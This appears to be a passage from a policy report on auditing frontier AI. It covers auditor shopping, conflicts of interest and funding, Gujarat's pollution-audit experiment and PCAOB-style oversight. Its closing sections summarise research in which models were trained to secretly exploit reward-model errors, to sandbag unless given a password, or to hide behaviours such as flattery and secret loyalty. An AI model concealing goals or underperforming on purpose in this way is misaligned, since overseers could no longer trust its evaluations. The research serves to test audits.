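The earlier example, in which 100 of 1,000 systems have a serious flaw, can show how much these differences matter. Suppose a strict auditor catches 80% of the flaws and a lax one catches 20%, while both fail 10% of sound systems. The lax auditor may be honest but lack skill or time.

If systems are assigned to the two auditors at random, each auditor gets 50 flawed systems and 450 sound ones. The strict auditor passes 10 of the flawed systems and the lax auditor passes 40. Each passes 405 of the sound ones. For a reader who does not know which auditor issued a pass, 50 of the 860 systems that passed are flawed, or 5.8%. The share would be the same if each auditor had caught half of its flawed systems.

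But developers usually choose their auditors. Suppose every developer with a flawed system picks the lax auditor, while developers with sound systems still split evenly. The lax auditor now passes 80 flawed systems and 405 sound ones, so a system known to have passed its audit has a 16.5% chance of being flawed. That is higher than the 10% chance before any audit, because choosing the lax auditor is itself evidence of a flaw.

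| How systems reach the auditors | Risk after a pass, auditor unknown | After a pass from the strict auditor | After a pass from the lax auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.8% | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| All flawed systems go to the lax auditor | 9.0% | 0% | 16.5% |

This effect can occur even though few developers know for certain that their system has a serious flaw. A system that passes the lax auditor's audit has more than the original 10% risk of being flawed once 57 of the 100 flawed systems go to that auditor, compared with 50 by chance. A developer that has only worrying test results and prefers an easy audit could contribute to that increase.

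Naming the auditors helps only readers who know how good each one is. With auditors assigned at random and a 3% risk tolerance, a pass from an unnamed auditor doesn't justify release. If readers know which auditor is strict, the 415 systems that passed the strict audit can be released at a 2.4% risk. Developers with sound systems would then have a reason to choose the strict auditor, and choosing the lax one would look more suspicious.

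### Why the differences persist

In many markets, customers eventually leave a bad supplier, but a company that buys an audit may never find out what the auditor missed. Even if every flaw came to light, telling good auditors from bad ones would take a long time. With random assignment, the strict auditor would have a spotless record after ten passes about 78% of the time, and the lax auditor about 39% of the time. Frontier AI has few developers, so an auditor may take years to reach even ten comparable audits. Until then, clients can compare price and speed much more easily than quality, and the less thorough auditor has an advantage on both.

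Published reports could help buyers compare auditors, but the reports in New York were hard to find and sometimes hard to interpret. The city kept no central collection, and Gerchick and colleagues saw employers replace old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers could not tell which job 62% of the audits concerned. Several companies using tools from the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits that seemed to contain results from the same analysis. Readers could easily have mistaken these audits for separate confirmations.

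Standards are not yet good enough to make up for this. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, explain that auditors disagree about whether to examine the data, the model or the way a company manages its developers, and about how good a result has to be. A pass mark of 50% might be as easy to defend as one of 80%. More detailed rules do not always resolve these disagreements. New York's law prescribed the formula for the impact ratio, but auditors still disagreed about how to apply it. The law's scope was also too narrow, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites the law as an example of a mandate that seems to have done too little to change employers' behavior.

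The shortage of qualified people adds to the problem, and training more takes time. Several organizations now offer certificates for AI auditors. Faveri and colleagues warn that these organizations may compete by making their courses cheaper and quicker, which would lower training quality, but they gave no evidence that this had already happened. A shortage can lower quality even without bad training, because an auditor with too many clients has less time for each, and a client that cannot find a specialist may settle for a generalist.

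### When variety is useful

Some variety in audit methods is valuable because one method can catch what another misses, which is also why a second audit should use a different method from the first. If every tester of facial recognition had copied the method NIST used before 2019, all of them would have missed the difference in accuracy between demographic groups. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, feared the law would define audits too narrowly. Its survey respondents were almost evenly split on whether regulation should define what an audit involves or only set standards and guidelines.

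Suppose half of the serious flaws concern hacking and half concern deception. One specialist catches 80% of the hacking flaws and 20% of the deception flaws, and another does the reverse. Each catches only half of all flaws, so a pass from either one leaves a 5.8% risk. But if both examine every system and their mistakes are independent, they miss only 16% of the flaws between them, and two passes reduce the risk to 2.1%. This is within the 3% tolerance, whereas two passes from the 50% auditors described earlier leave a 3.3% risk. Frontier AI already has such specialists, including Apollo Research for deception and SecureBio for biology.

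The benefit of variety among auditors disappears if the developer needs only one pass and can choose who gives it. A developer that suspects its model of deceiving people could hire the hacking specialist. If every developer with a flawed system chose the specialist who was weak on its flaw, a pass would leave a 9.0% risk, even if readers knew the auditor's name. Variety therefore helps when several auditors examine the same system, a failure from any of them counts, and each report states what the auditor looked for.

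This argument supports using auditors with different methods and specialties, but it doesn't justify differences in effort or candor. Using the lax auditor from the earlier example alongside the strict one would lower the risk after a pass only from 2.4% to 2.1%, even if their mistakes were independent. It would also raise the number of sound systems that fail at least one audit from 90 to 171.

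## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Lax auditors can stay in business because the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. It can also hire someone else next time, so the auditor has to weigh telling the truth against keeping the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market that worked differently. They had tested an alternative on pollution auditors in India, and their experiment remains the best evidence of what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

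### How the conflict affects an audit

An auditor can be biased without being corrupt, because a doubtful finding starts to look minor once the auditor is deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors in this position find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

Even slight leniency can make an audit useless for deciding whether to release a system. The auditor described earlier finds 80% of serious flaws, and its pass lowers a 10% risk to 2.4%. If it dismisses one in four of its findings, its detection rate drops to 60% and a pass leaves a 4.7% risk. With a 3% risk tolerance, it can dismiss only about one finding in sixteen before a pass no longer justifies release.

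A company can also get a good result by keeping the audit's scope narrow, even if everything in the report is true. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP had hired, approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the silicone, and the rules did not require the certifier to test any implants. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. An AI auditor who examines only the model the company presents, on dates the company knows, could miss a hidden model in the same way.

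An auditor that hopes for repeat business has a reason to soften its findings. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, which at least makes it harder for a client to pay only for a rating it likes.

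AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator that needs access to a developer's next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would annoy that developer. An evaluator that works with only five developers would lose a fifth of what it studies if one of them stopped cooperating.

An auditor that sells a client other services has more income to lose by offending it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting, so a partner who challenged Enron's accounts risked more than the audit fee. Enron went bankrupt the following year after admitting that it had overstated its profits. American law now restricts what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit. An AI auditor that had also designed a developer's safeguards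 would have a further conflict of interest, because a bad result would reflect on its own work.

An auditor may also hope to work for the company one day. AI companies pay well, and METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, gave their "skyrocketing" pay as one reason fundraising limits whom METR can recruit. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. These would make a future job at the company less tempting, but in a field of a few hundred people they would also temporarily keep some of the best-qualified candidates out of auditing.

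The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows the danger of letting the client supply the evidence. EY approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money supposedly held there, and had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. An AI auditor checking how much computing power a developer used could make the same mistake by accepting the developer's own logs instead of getting the original records from the cloud provider. Changing who pays would not prevent this, though an auditor the client cannot dismiss may find it easier to seek evidence elsewhere.

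### How frontier evaluators are funded now

According to Brundage and colleagues, most organizations that assess AI are funded by a mix of donations and payments from frontier developers. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors. It names many of them, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems.

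METR also refuses gifts from frontier companies' employees, or gifts made at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Barnes described a looser rule in an undated post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. METR was then open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. In the same post, she listed free access to models as another source of conflicting incentives, which METR still accepts. Several companies let it use their models for research even when it is not evaluating them. If a company withdrew this access, METR would have to pay for it or do without.

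METR's list of donors gives no amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether a donor provides 1% of the budget or 40%. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists in *Support us* the date and size of every donation of at least $70,000, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. An organization can have good reasons for discretion. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for matters such as funding and relationships with labs, the lowest of which is public. METR promises that its assessments of companies will disclose any conflict of interest it could not remove.

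Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries. Charging makes it easier for evaluators to hire staff and meet demand, but it also makes the terms of each contract more important to anyone reading the results.

AVERI, a think tank that promotes auditing, had raised $7.5 million by its launch. Kahn reported that it wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. Its donors include Coefficient Giving and some employees of AI companies. The Decoder quoted Brundage as saying that these employees "know where the bodies are buried". They may want more scrutiny than their managers do, but they may also own shares that would lose value after a harsh audit. AVERI has no audit clients, so its conflict of interest is milder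 than it would be for METR, but AVERI helps write the standards that auditors will use.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In the 1990s, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an independent audit every year, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The plants hired and paid the auditors. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

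A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The plants that disclosed a price paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For two years, the chosen plants had to accept an auditor assigned by lottery. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.

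Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges check some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors.

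Audit reports under the old system were largely false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

Across all pollutants, 44.3% of back-checks under the old system were over the limit, but only 15.5% of the auditors' readings were. Under the new system, the figures were about 38.5% and 33.1%. The gap, which measures false reports of compliance, shrank by about 80%, from 28.8 to 5.4 percentage points. Auditors reported at most 35% of violations under the old system and at most 86% under the new one. If an AI auditor's detection rate rose from 35% to 86%, a pass would lower a 10% risk of a serious flaw to 1.7% instead of 7.4%, assuming the same 10% false alarm rate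 as before.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. This helps to show that the rules mattered more than who the auditors were. A more direct test, comparing these firms' readings with back-checks, found a difference in the same direction, but the result was less certain because there was less data.

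Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the average difference look larger, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

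The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from honest reports. Plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold received a closure warning or lost their utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for plants just over the limit.

The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. They argue that each reform depends on the others. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. They estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. The experiment also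 lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. Plants pay the fee, but software picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor regulators have any say in the match, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. As of 2019, though, the regulator had not introduced on-site back-checks. By the researchers' argument, random assignment and fixed fees may not keep auditors honest without them. Officials were instead reading the audit reports, which may not reveal an invented number. 3ie could not get a reason from the officials, but suggests a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

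### What would work with few companies and few auditors

The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but frontier AI has only a handful of qualified auditors, and many of them specialize. If a lottery had four auditors, and one had family ties to the developer and another had just advised it, only two could be chosen without a conflict of interest. The lottery might also assign a biology specialist to a model whose main danger is deception.

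Much of the lottery's benefit came from preventing plants from dismissing their auditors or bargaining over the price. A regulator could do the same for AI by appointing a suitable auditor for a fixed term. However, officials would have to judge which auditor was suitable, and companies could lobby them. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor surely would. But a long appointment also gives the auditor time to become friendly with the client. One compromise is to require a change of auditor after, say, three years.

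A central pool would be easy to adopt, since a few large companies are simpler to bill than hundreds of small plants. Setting the fee would be harder. The Gujarat auditors all did much the same work, so a flat rate was fair. An AI audit, however, might take three weeks or a year. If the fee were too low, auditors would do less thorough work, as they did in Gujarat. The body that runs the pool could agree on a fee with the auditor before each audit, without letting the company negotiate.

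Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest to copy, because it requires a second measurement to check the auditor's answer against, and nobody has one for whether a model would betray its operators. Ranking auditors also makes little sense in a small group, because one of four would always be in the bottom quarter, even if all four did excellent work. Bonuses could be practical for narrow, repeatable measurements, such as how often a filter fails on a fixed set of requests.

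Duflo and colleagues think auditors have better incentives when there are only a few of them, even if clients hire them, presumably because each has a valuable reputation to protect. But they add that recent American experience shows that having few auditors isn't enough without supervision. The regulator's power to punish matters too. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat responded to honest audits because the state could cut off their electricity. An AI developer that faces no penalty for bad audit results has less reason to improve.

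### Why paying for violations can backfire

A government that wants thorough audits might offer auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. The government would pay only for results, and better auditors should earn more. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this could fail.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor chooses between high-quality work, which catches 60% of unsafe companies in the main example, and low-quality work, which catches none. An auditor loses 1 unit by doing high-quality work and breaks even by doing low-quality work. The government can't tell in advance which auditors do high-quality work, but the companies can, and they know how good their own auditor is before deciding how safe to be.

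A company that skips safety work develops its system faster and is more likely to beat its rival to a large prize, but it risks a disaster. If it is caught, it has to slow down, to half the speed of a safe company in the main example. Bova and colleagues focus on cases where society would be better off if companies were safe but competition pushes them to take risks. Auditors and companies gradually copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

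The table shows what an auditor earns per company if the government offers 1.2 units, either as a bounty for catching an unsafe company or as a fee that the auditor must return if it misses one.

| What the companies do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Returnable fee, good auditor | Returnable fee, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
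| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, the poor auditor always does better. A larger bounty would help only at first, because the government would still pay only for catching harm, not for preventing it. At 3 units, a good auditor facing unsafe companies would earn 0.8. But those companies would soon learn to behave whenever they had a good auditor, who would then have nobody to catch and would lose 1 unit again. Auditors would stop investing in good work, and the companies would go back to cutting corners.

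Bova and colleagues therefore favor "vigilant incentives", in which every auditor receives the fee and returns it only if the government finds that the auditor missed something it should have caught. When companies adapt to their auditor, as in the table's last row, good work then earns 0.2 and poor work earns nothing. The fee only has to exceed the extra cost of good work, which is 1 unit here.

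The returnable fee doesn't work perfectly even in the model. If every company is safe regardless of its auditor, a poor auditor earns 1.2 units and a good one 0.2, so auditors become complacent and some companies start taking risks again. A larger fee reduces this problem, but it also pays for strict auditing where the danger is small, which slows useful products. Combining the fee with bounties is risky too. Good auditing survived when bounties made up 10% of the money but collapsed at 20%.

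The result depends on several assumptions, including that poor auditors detect nothing. Bova and colleagues assumed this for simplicity, and they report that the returnable fee does less to encourage good work as poor auditors get better at detection. The result also assumes that good auditing is less profitable than bad. If customers paid enough extra for a respected auditor, no subsidy would be necessary.

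The case against bounties depends more on the assumption that companies know their auditor's quality in advance. That assumption is plausible, because a company watches its auditors work and can ask others in the industry. But an AI developer makes many safety decisions during training, perhaps before it knows who the auditor will be. If it could not adapt to the auditor in time, a good auditor would still find violations, and a large enough bounty could work. Appointing the auditor late, or adding an unexpected second one, would make adapting harder.

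The greatest practical weakness of the returnable fee is that somebody has to discover the auditor's misses. The model assumes the government always does. If it discovered only half of them, a poor auditor would keep the fee half the time, and the fee would have to exceed 2 units instead of 1 to make good work more profitable. If it discovered one in ten, the fee would have to exceed 10 units. Flaws in frontier models may stay hidden for years, so a government would need its own means of finding them, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

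The model also fits a market with many AI companies better than the current one. The returnable fee helped less when there were 10 companies instead of 50. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, but the model leaves out competition between auditors. Bova and colleagues expect that including it would make having few auditors more harmful. The model also leaves out collusion, though a company about to win an enormous market could offer its auditor far more than any government fee.

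Rewards for finding software bugs have a good record, and Bova and colleagues explain why their warning does not apply to such rewards. A company that offers them wants to know about its bugs and is rarely punished for having them, so it has no reason to hide them. The warning does apply to a ranking of auditors by how many violations they uncover. Such a ranking would place a good auditor of careful companies near the bottom and tempt others to exaggerate. The bonus in Gujarat avoided this problem by rewarding accuracy, which an auditor could achieve whether the plant was clean or dirty.

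### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy and business customers in high-stakes fields. They don't recommend any of them, because there is little evidence about how well each works. The table also includes direct government funding and the donations that support much of the work today.

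| Who pays | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The company under audit | The money is available, and those who create the risk bear the cost | The auditor wants to keep the client |
| All developers, through a levy | No single company can withhold the fee | The companies may gain control of the body that spends it |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They can limit or exclude the largest losses |
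| Business customers | They want to know whether the product is safe | Each may wait for others to pay |
| Government | The auditor does not need to please the company | Budgets and political priorities change |
| Donors | The auditor can refuse company money | Funds are limited and may come from a few people with similar views |

Brundage and colleagues think having insurers or regulators pay auditors deserves particular attention. An insurer that underprices a dangerous developer loses money, so it should want an honest audit. This incentive works best for moderate losses. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster costs $50 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the damage and has little reason to worry about the rest. Insurers have also asked regulators about excluding AI risks from their policies, and an insurer has no reason to pay for an audit of a risk it doesn't cover.

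A levy could fund audits without burdening developers much. A charge of 0.01% on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $1 million, about the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit. Deciding who spends the money is harder. An industry body with a board of developers could appoint undemanding auditors as easily as a single developer could, and it could do so for every developer at once. A regulator is a safer choice if it has the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones.

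Donations are a sensible way to fund research and early pilots, because donors can support work that no company wants. They are less suitable for routine audits of every developer, which need a predictable income. An evaluator whose donors are mostly worried about AI could also face pressure to emphasize danger, just as one paid by developers might play it down. Publishing the size of each donation, as Epoch AI does, at least lets readers look for such bias.

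A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Gujarat's plants still pay for their audits, but they no longer decide who does them or what they cost. A similar rule for AI would not require a new tax. An outside body would appoint the auditor, approve the audit's scope and set the fee, which the developer would pay. The developer could not end the contract early without that body's consent.

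Where developers still choose their own auditors, disclosure can make it easier to notice when they shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that make such shopping harder. Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to announce a change of auditor and say whether they had disagreed with the previous one about the accounts. Under the same rule, an AI developer could still replace an auditor who had found a serious problem, but its customers and insurers would know to ask why.

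## How auditors themselves can be checked

A developer that cannot choose or dismiss its auditor has one less way to get a lenient report, but the auditor may still be bad at the job. Outsiders cannot tell unless someone checks the auditor. Qualifications and paperwork are the easiest things to check, but the deployment formula uses a detection rate, and only a few of the available checks measure anything close to one.

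### Accreditation

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that an auditor is competent and impartial. In established fields such as information security, a national accreditation body reviews a certifier's procedures, checks its staff's qualifications and watches some of its auditors at work. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify how companies manage AI. Those certificates cover matters such as who approves a release but do not establish whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

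For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a credentialing program with a basic tier that covers AI systems, audit methods and ethics. The program would also offer endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity and alignment. An organization would qualify by having credentialed staff and a system for controlling the quality of its work. Because the field is small, people without credentials could still do limited technical jobs. Brundage and colleagues also want to train graduate students and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and would benefit from the income.

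An accreditor assesses what an auditor can do, which may differ from what the auditor does on a particular job. Gujarat's regulator recertified its pollution auditors every two years, yet their reports were still largely false. Accreditation is therefore better at keeping out unqualified auditors than at catching lazy or compromised ones. The accreditor must also be willing to withdraw its approval, which is hard if it depends on the auditors' fees.

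Auditors of frontier AI do not yet have to meet a common entry requirement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, points out that the accord AI companies signed in September calls for independent assessments but does not define who is qualified to do them. California is setting up its own scheme for designating auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a stricter definition, but she is right about this omission.

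### Inspecting audit files

An inspector can learn more by reviewing an auditor's work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress created after Enron's collapse, reviews the work of firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and most others every three years.

PCAOB inspectors mostly pick audits that seem likely to contain mistakes, and they choose some others at random. PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* states that the audit firm has no say in the selection. In 2019, 71% of the audits picked at the largest firms were chosen for their risk and 22% at random, according to the *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body. The inspectors read the working papers on a few areas, such as revenue, and interview the audit team. If they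 still see a problem after discussing it with the firm, they send a written comment, and the firm can reply before the board decides what to publish. PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* reserves the most serious category for audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

The latest PCAOB inspection results vary a great deal from firm to firm (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025*).

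| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | Seriously deficient, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 64 | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 64 | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 64 | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 29 | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. KPMG's 13%, for example, is 8 deficient audits, and Deloitte's 5% is 3. The gap between BDO and Deloitte is too large to be easily explained by chance, although the two firms' riskiest clients may not be equally hard to audit. Inspectors choose audits where they expect problems, so these figures don't show what share of all a firm's audits are deficient. Results are worse in some other parts of the market. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage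 Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

A deficient financial audit can still reach the right conclusion. In 2019, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 25% of the audits they examined at the largest firms, but only 3% had led to a wrong opinion and 1% to corrected accounts. The true share of wrong opinions may have been higher, because inspectors see the auditor's files and the client's public statements but not the client's own books. They may therefore miss a wrong opinion when a client has skilfully deceived the auditor and the files look excellent.

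An inspector of AI audits would face the same limit. The file on the ransomware test described earlier might show that the auditor gave up after two days or lowered the pass mark after seeing the results. But if the model had recognized the test and behaved well, the file would show nothing wrong. File inspection measures how carefully auditors worked, and careful auditors probably catch more, but an inspector can't calculate their detection rate from the results. The sample would also be small. If an inspector reviewed 12 frontier audits a year and the number of deficient ones fell from three to one, the drop could easily be due to chance.

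### The PCAOB's troubles in 2026

The four largest firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that audits improved that much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculated that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% or 17%, and that a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. He suspects that the board removed some of its inspectors' findings, though he admits that this is speculation. A firm can contest a draft report before the board, and can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review it. This year's four reports were spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all carried the same date. The last was for EY, the firm that had improved the most.

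EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. Kramer had complained that the PCAOB offered no analysis of the improvement, but *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October PCAOB staff said quality had risen across a broad range of firms. Internationally, however, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding has grown since 2022, with a slight increase in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Inspection methods differ between countries, so the contrast does not prove Kramer right, but it is a reason to want a better public explanation.

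The PCAOB's weakened position makes his suspicion harder to dismiss. The SEC has replaced all but one of its board members, and Law360's *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries* reports a 9.4% cut to its 2026 budget. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. Enforcement has also dropped. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 auditing cases before its previous chair left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. The five specialist enforcement units it set up in November, described in Bramwell's *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, may reverse the decline.

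Logothetis makes a reasonable argument that inspectors should concentrate on each firm's quality-control system and use individual audit files mainly to confirm how it works. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he acknowledged that inspectors draw conclusions about a whole firm from "a non-statistical sample" of its audits. He also recalled that people at Enron's auditor had sometimes known the right accounting answer, but the firm had no reliable way to make sure it prevailed.

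The law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality-control system secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months. Logothetis says he does not intend to make reporting less transparent. But in September the PCAOB (2026) also dropped a rule that would have made the largest firms appoint an outsider to independently judge their quality control, and the SEC has since approved the change. Inspectors will thus rely more on the firms' own systems, without the extra outside scrutiny the rule would have required.

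### A similar body for AI

Brundage and colleagues take the PCAOB as the main model for an "auditor of auditors" in AI. This body would be a non-profit that sets minimum standards, inspects audits, accredits auditors, and fines them or withdraws their accreditation. It would have authority because the government would approve its standards, and because it would be independent of the civil service, it could pay enough to hire people whom AI companies also want. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) also argue for mandatory audits by professional auditors whom the government oversees.

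The standards would describe what an audit has to achieve and leave the choice of methods open. Rules that take years to revise would soon be out of date, and auditors would concentrate on satisfying them. But loose rules make it easier for developers to shop for a favorable opinion. Brundage and colleagues do not claim to have found the right balance.

A proposal published in January 2026 would keep any single government from controlling the new oversight body by having several governments appoint and remove board members and by drawing its funding from several sources. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries. The PCAOB's experience since then is a good argument for this protection against control by one government. Such a board would be harder for one administration to replace, but also harder to create, and it might deadlock when a finding threatened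 one member country's leading AI company.

Passing the necessary laws will take time. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public reports, at least every three months, on the number and quality of audits. One measure would be whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. These reports could embarrass an auditor that does poor work, but their publishers could not bar it from auditing.

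### Repeating the audit

A body with access to the model could have a second team repeat the audit, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, instead of only reading the file. Brundage and colleagues list this among the inspection methods worth developing. The second team would need the same access as the first, and the developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model and its filters.

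Repeating an audit can help estimate what share of a system's real flaws an auditor finds, even when the total number is unknown. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose one auditor finds 8 flaws, another independently finds 10, and 5 of them are the same. The first auditor found 5 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the first auditor's 8 flaws are about half of the total, there are about 16 flaws, of which the two auditors have found 13.

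This estimate only works if a flaw found in one audit is no more likely than any other flaw to be found in the other. Usually, obvious flaws are easy for both teams to find. If the system had 8 more flaws that neither team's methods could detect, the true total would be 24 and the first auditor's detection rate would be 33%. The estimated detection rate is therefore better treated as an upper limit, and it is most useful when the second team uses different methods. If neither team finds any flaws, the rate can't be estimated.

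Having a second team repeat one in five audits, without telling auditors which, would give them a reason to be careful every time. It would add a fifth to the cost, whereas repeating every audit would double it. The oversight body, not the developer or the first auditor, would have to choose the audits and the second team. Developers may object that each extra team could leak secrets, a fair concern at a company that guards its weights closely.

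### Planting flaws on purpose

Testers can check an auditor by planting a flaw in a system and seeing whether the auditor finds it. In the best-known experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to secretly seek high ratings from the automated scorer used in its training, even when the scorer was wrong. They first trained the model on invented documents describing the scorer's errors, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contained chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of those errors and trained it to conceal this. The model also exploited other errors described in the documents, which it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

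Four teams that knew none of this investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. The result supports auditors' requests for deeper access, but it comes from one model and one unsuccessful team. It also doesn't show whether the successful teams needed the weights or the data more, since they had both. The invented documents explicitly described the errors that the model was exploiting, and a flaw that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

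Every team in that experiment had a flawed model, so a team that always assumed its model was flawed would have been right. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) corrected this by adding harmless models, so that false alarms count against auditors. Its flawed models deliberately do badly on tests unless someone supplies a password. To be included, a flawed model must score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, which shows that it has the hidden ability.

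Human teams are too slow to test dozens of models, so researchers have begun to automate audits. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country. Some learned the behavior from 3,000 sample conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to their behavior, and for some this training also penalized confessions.

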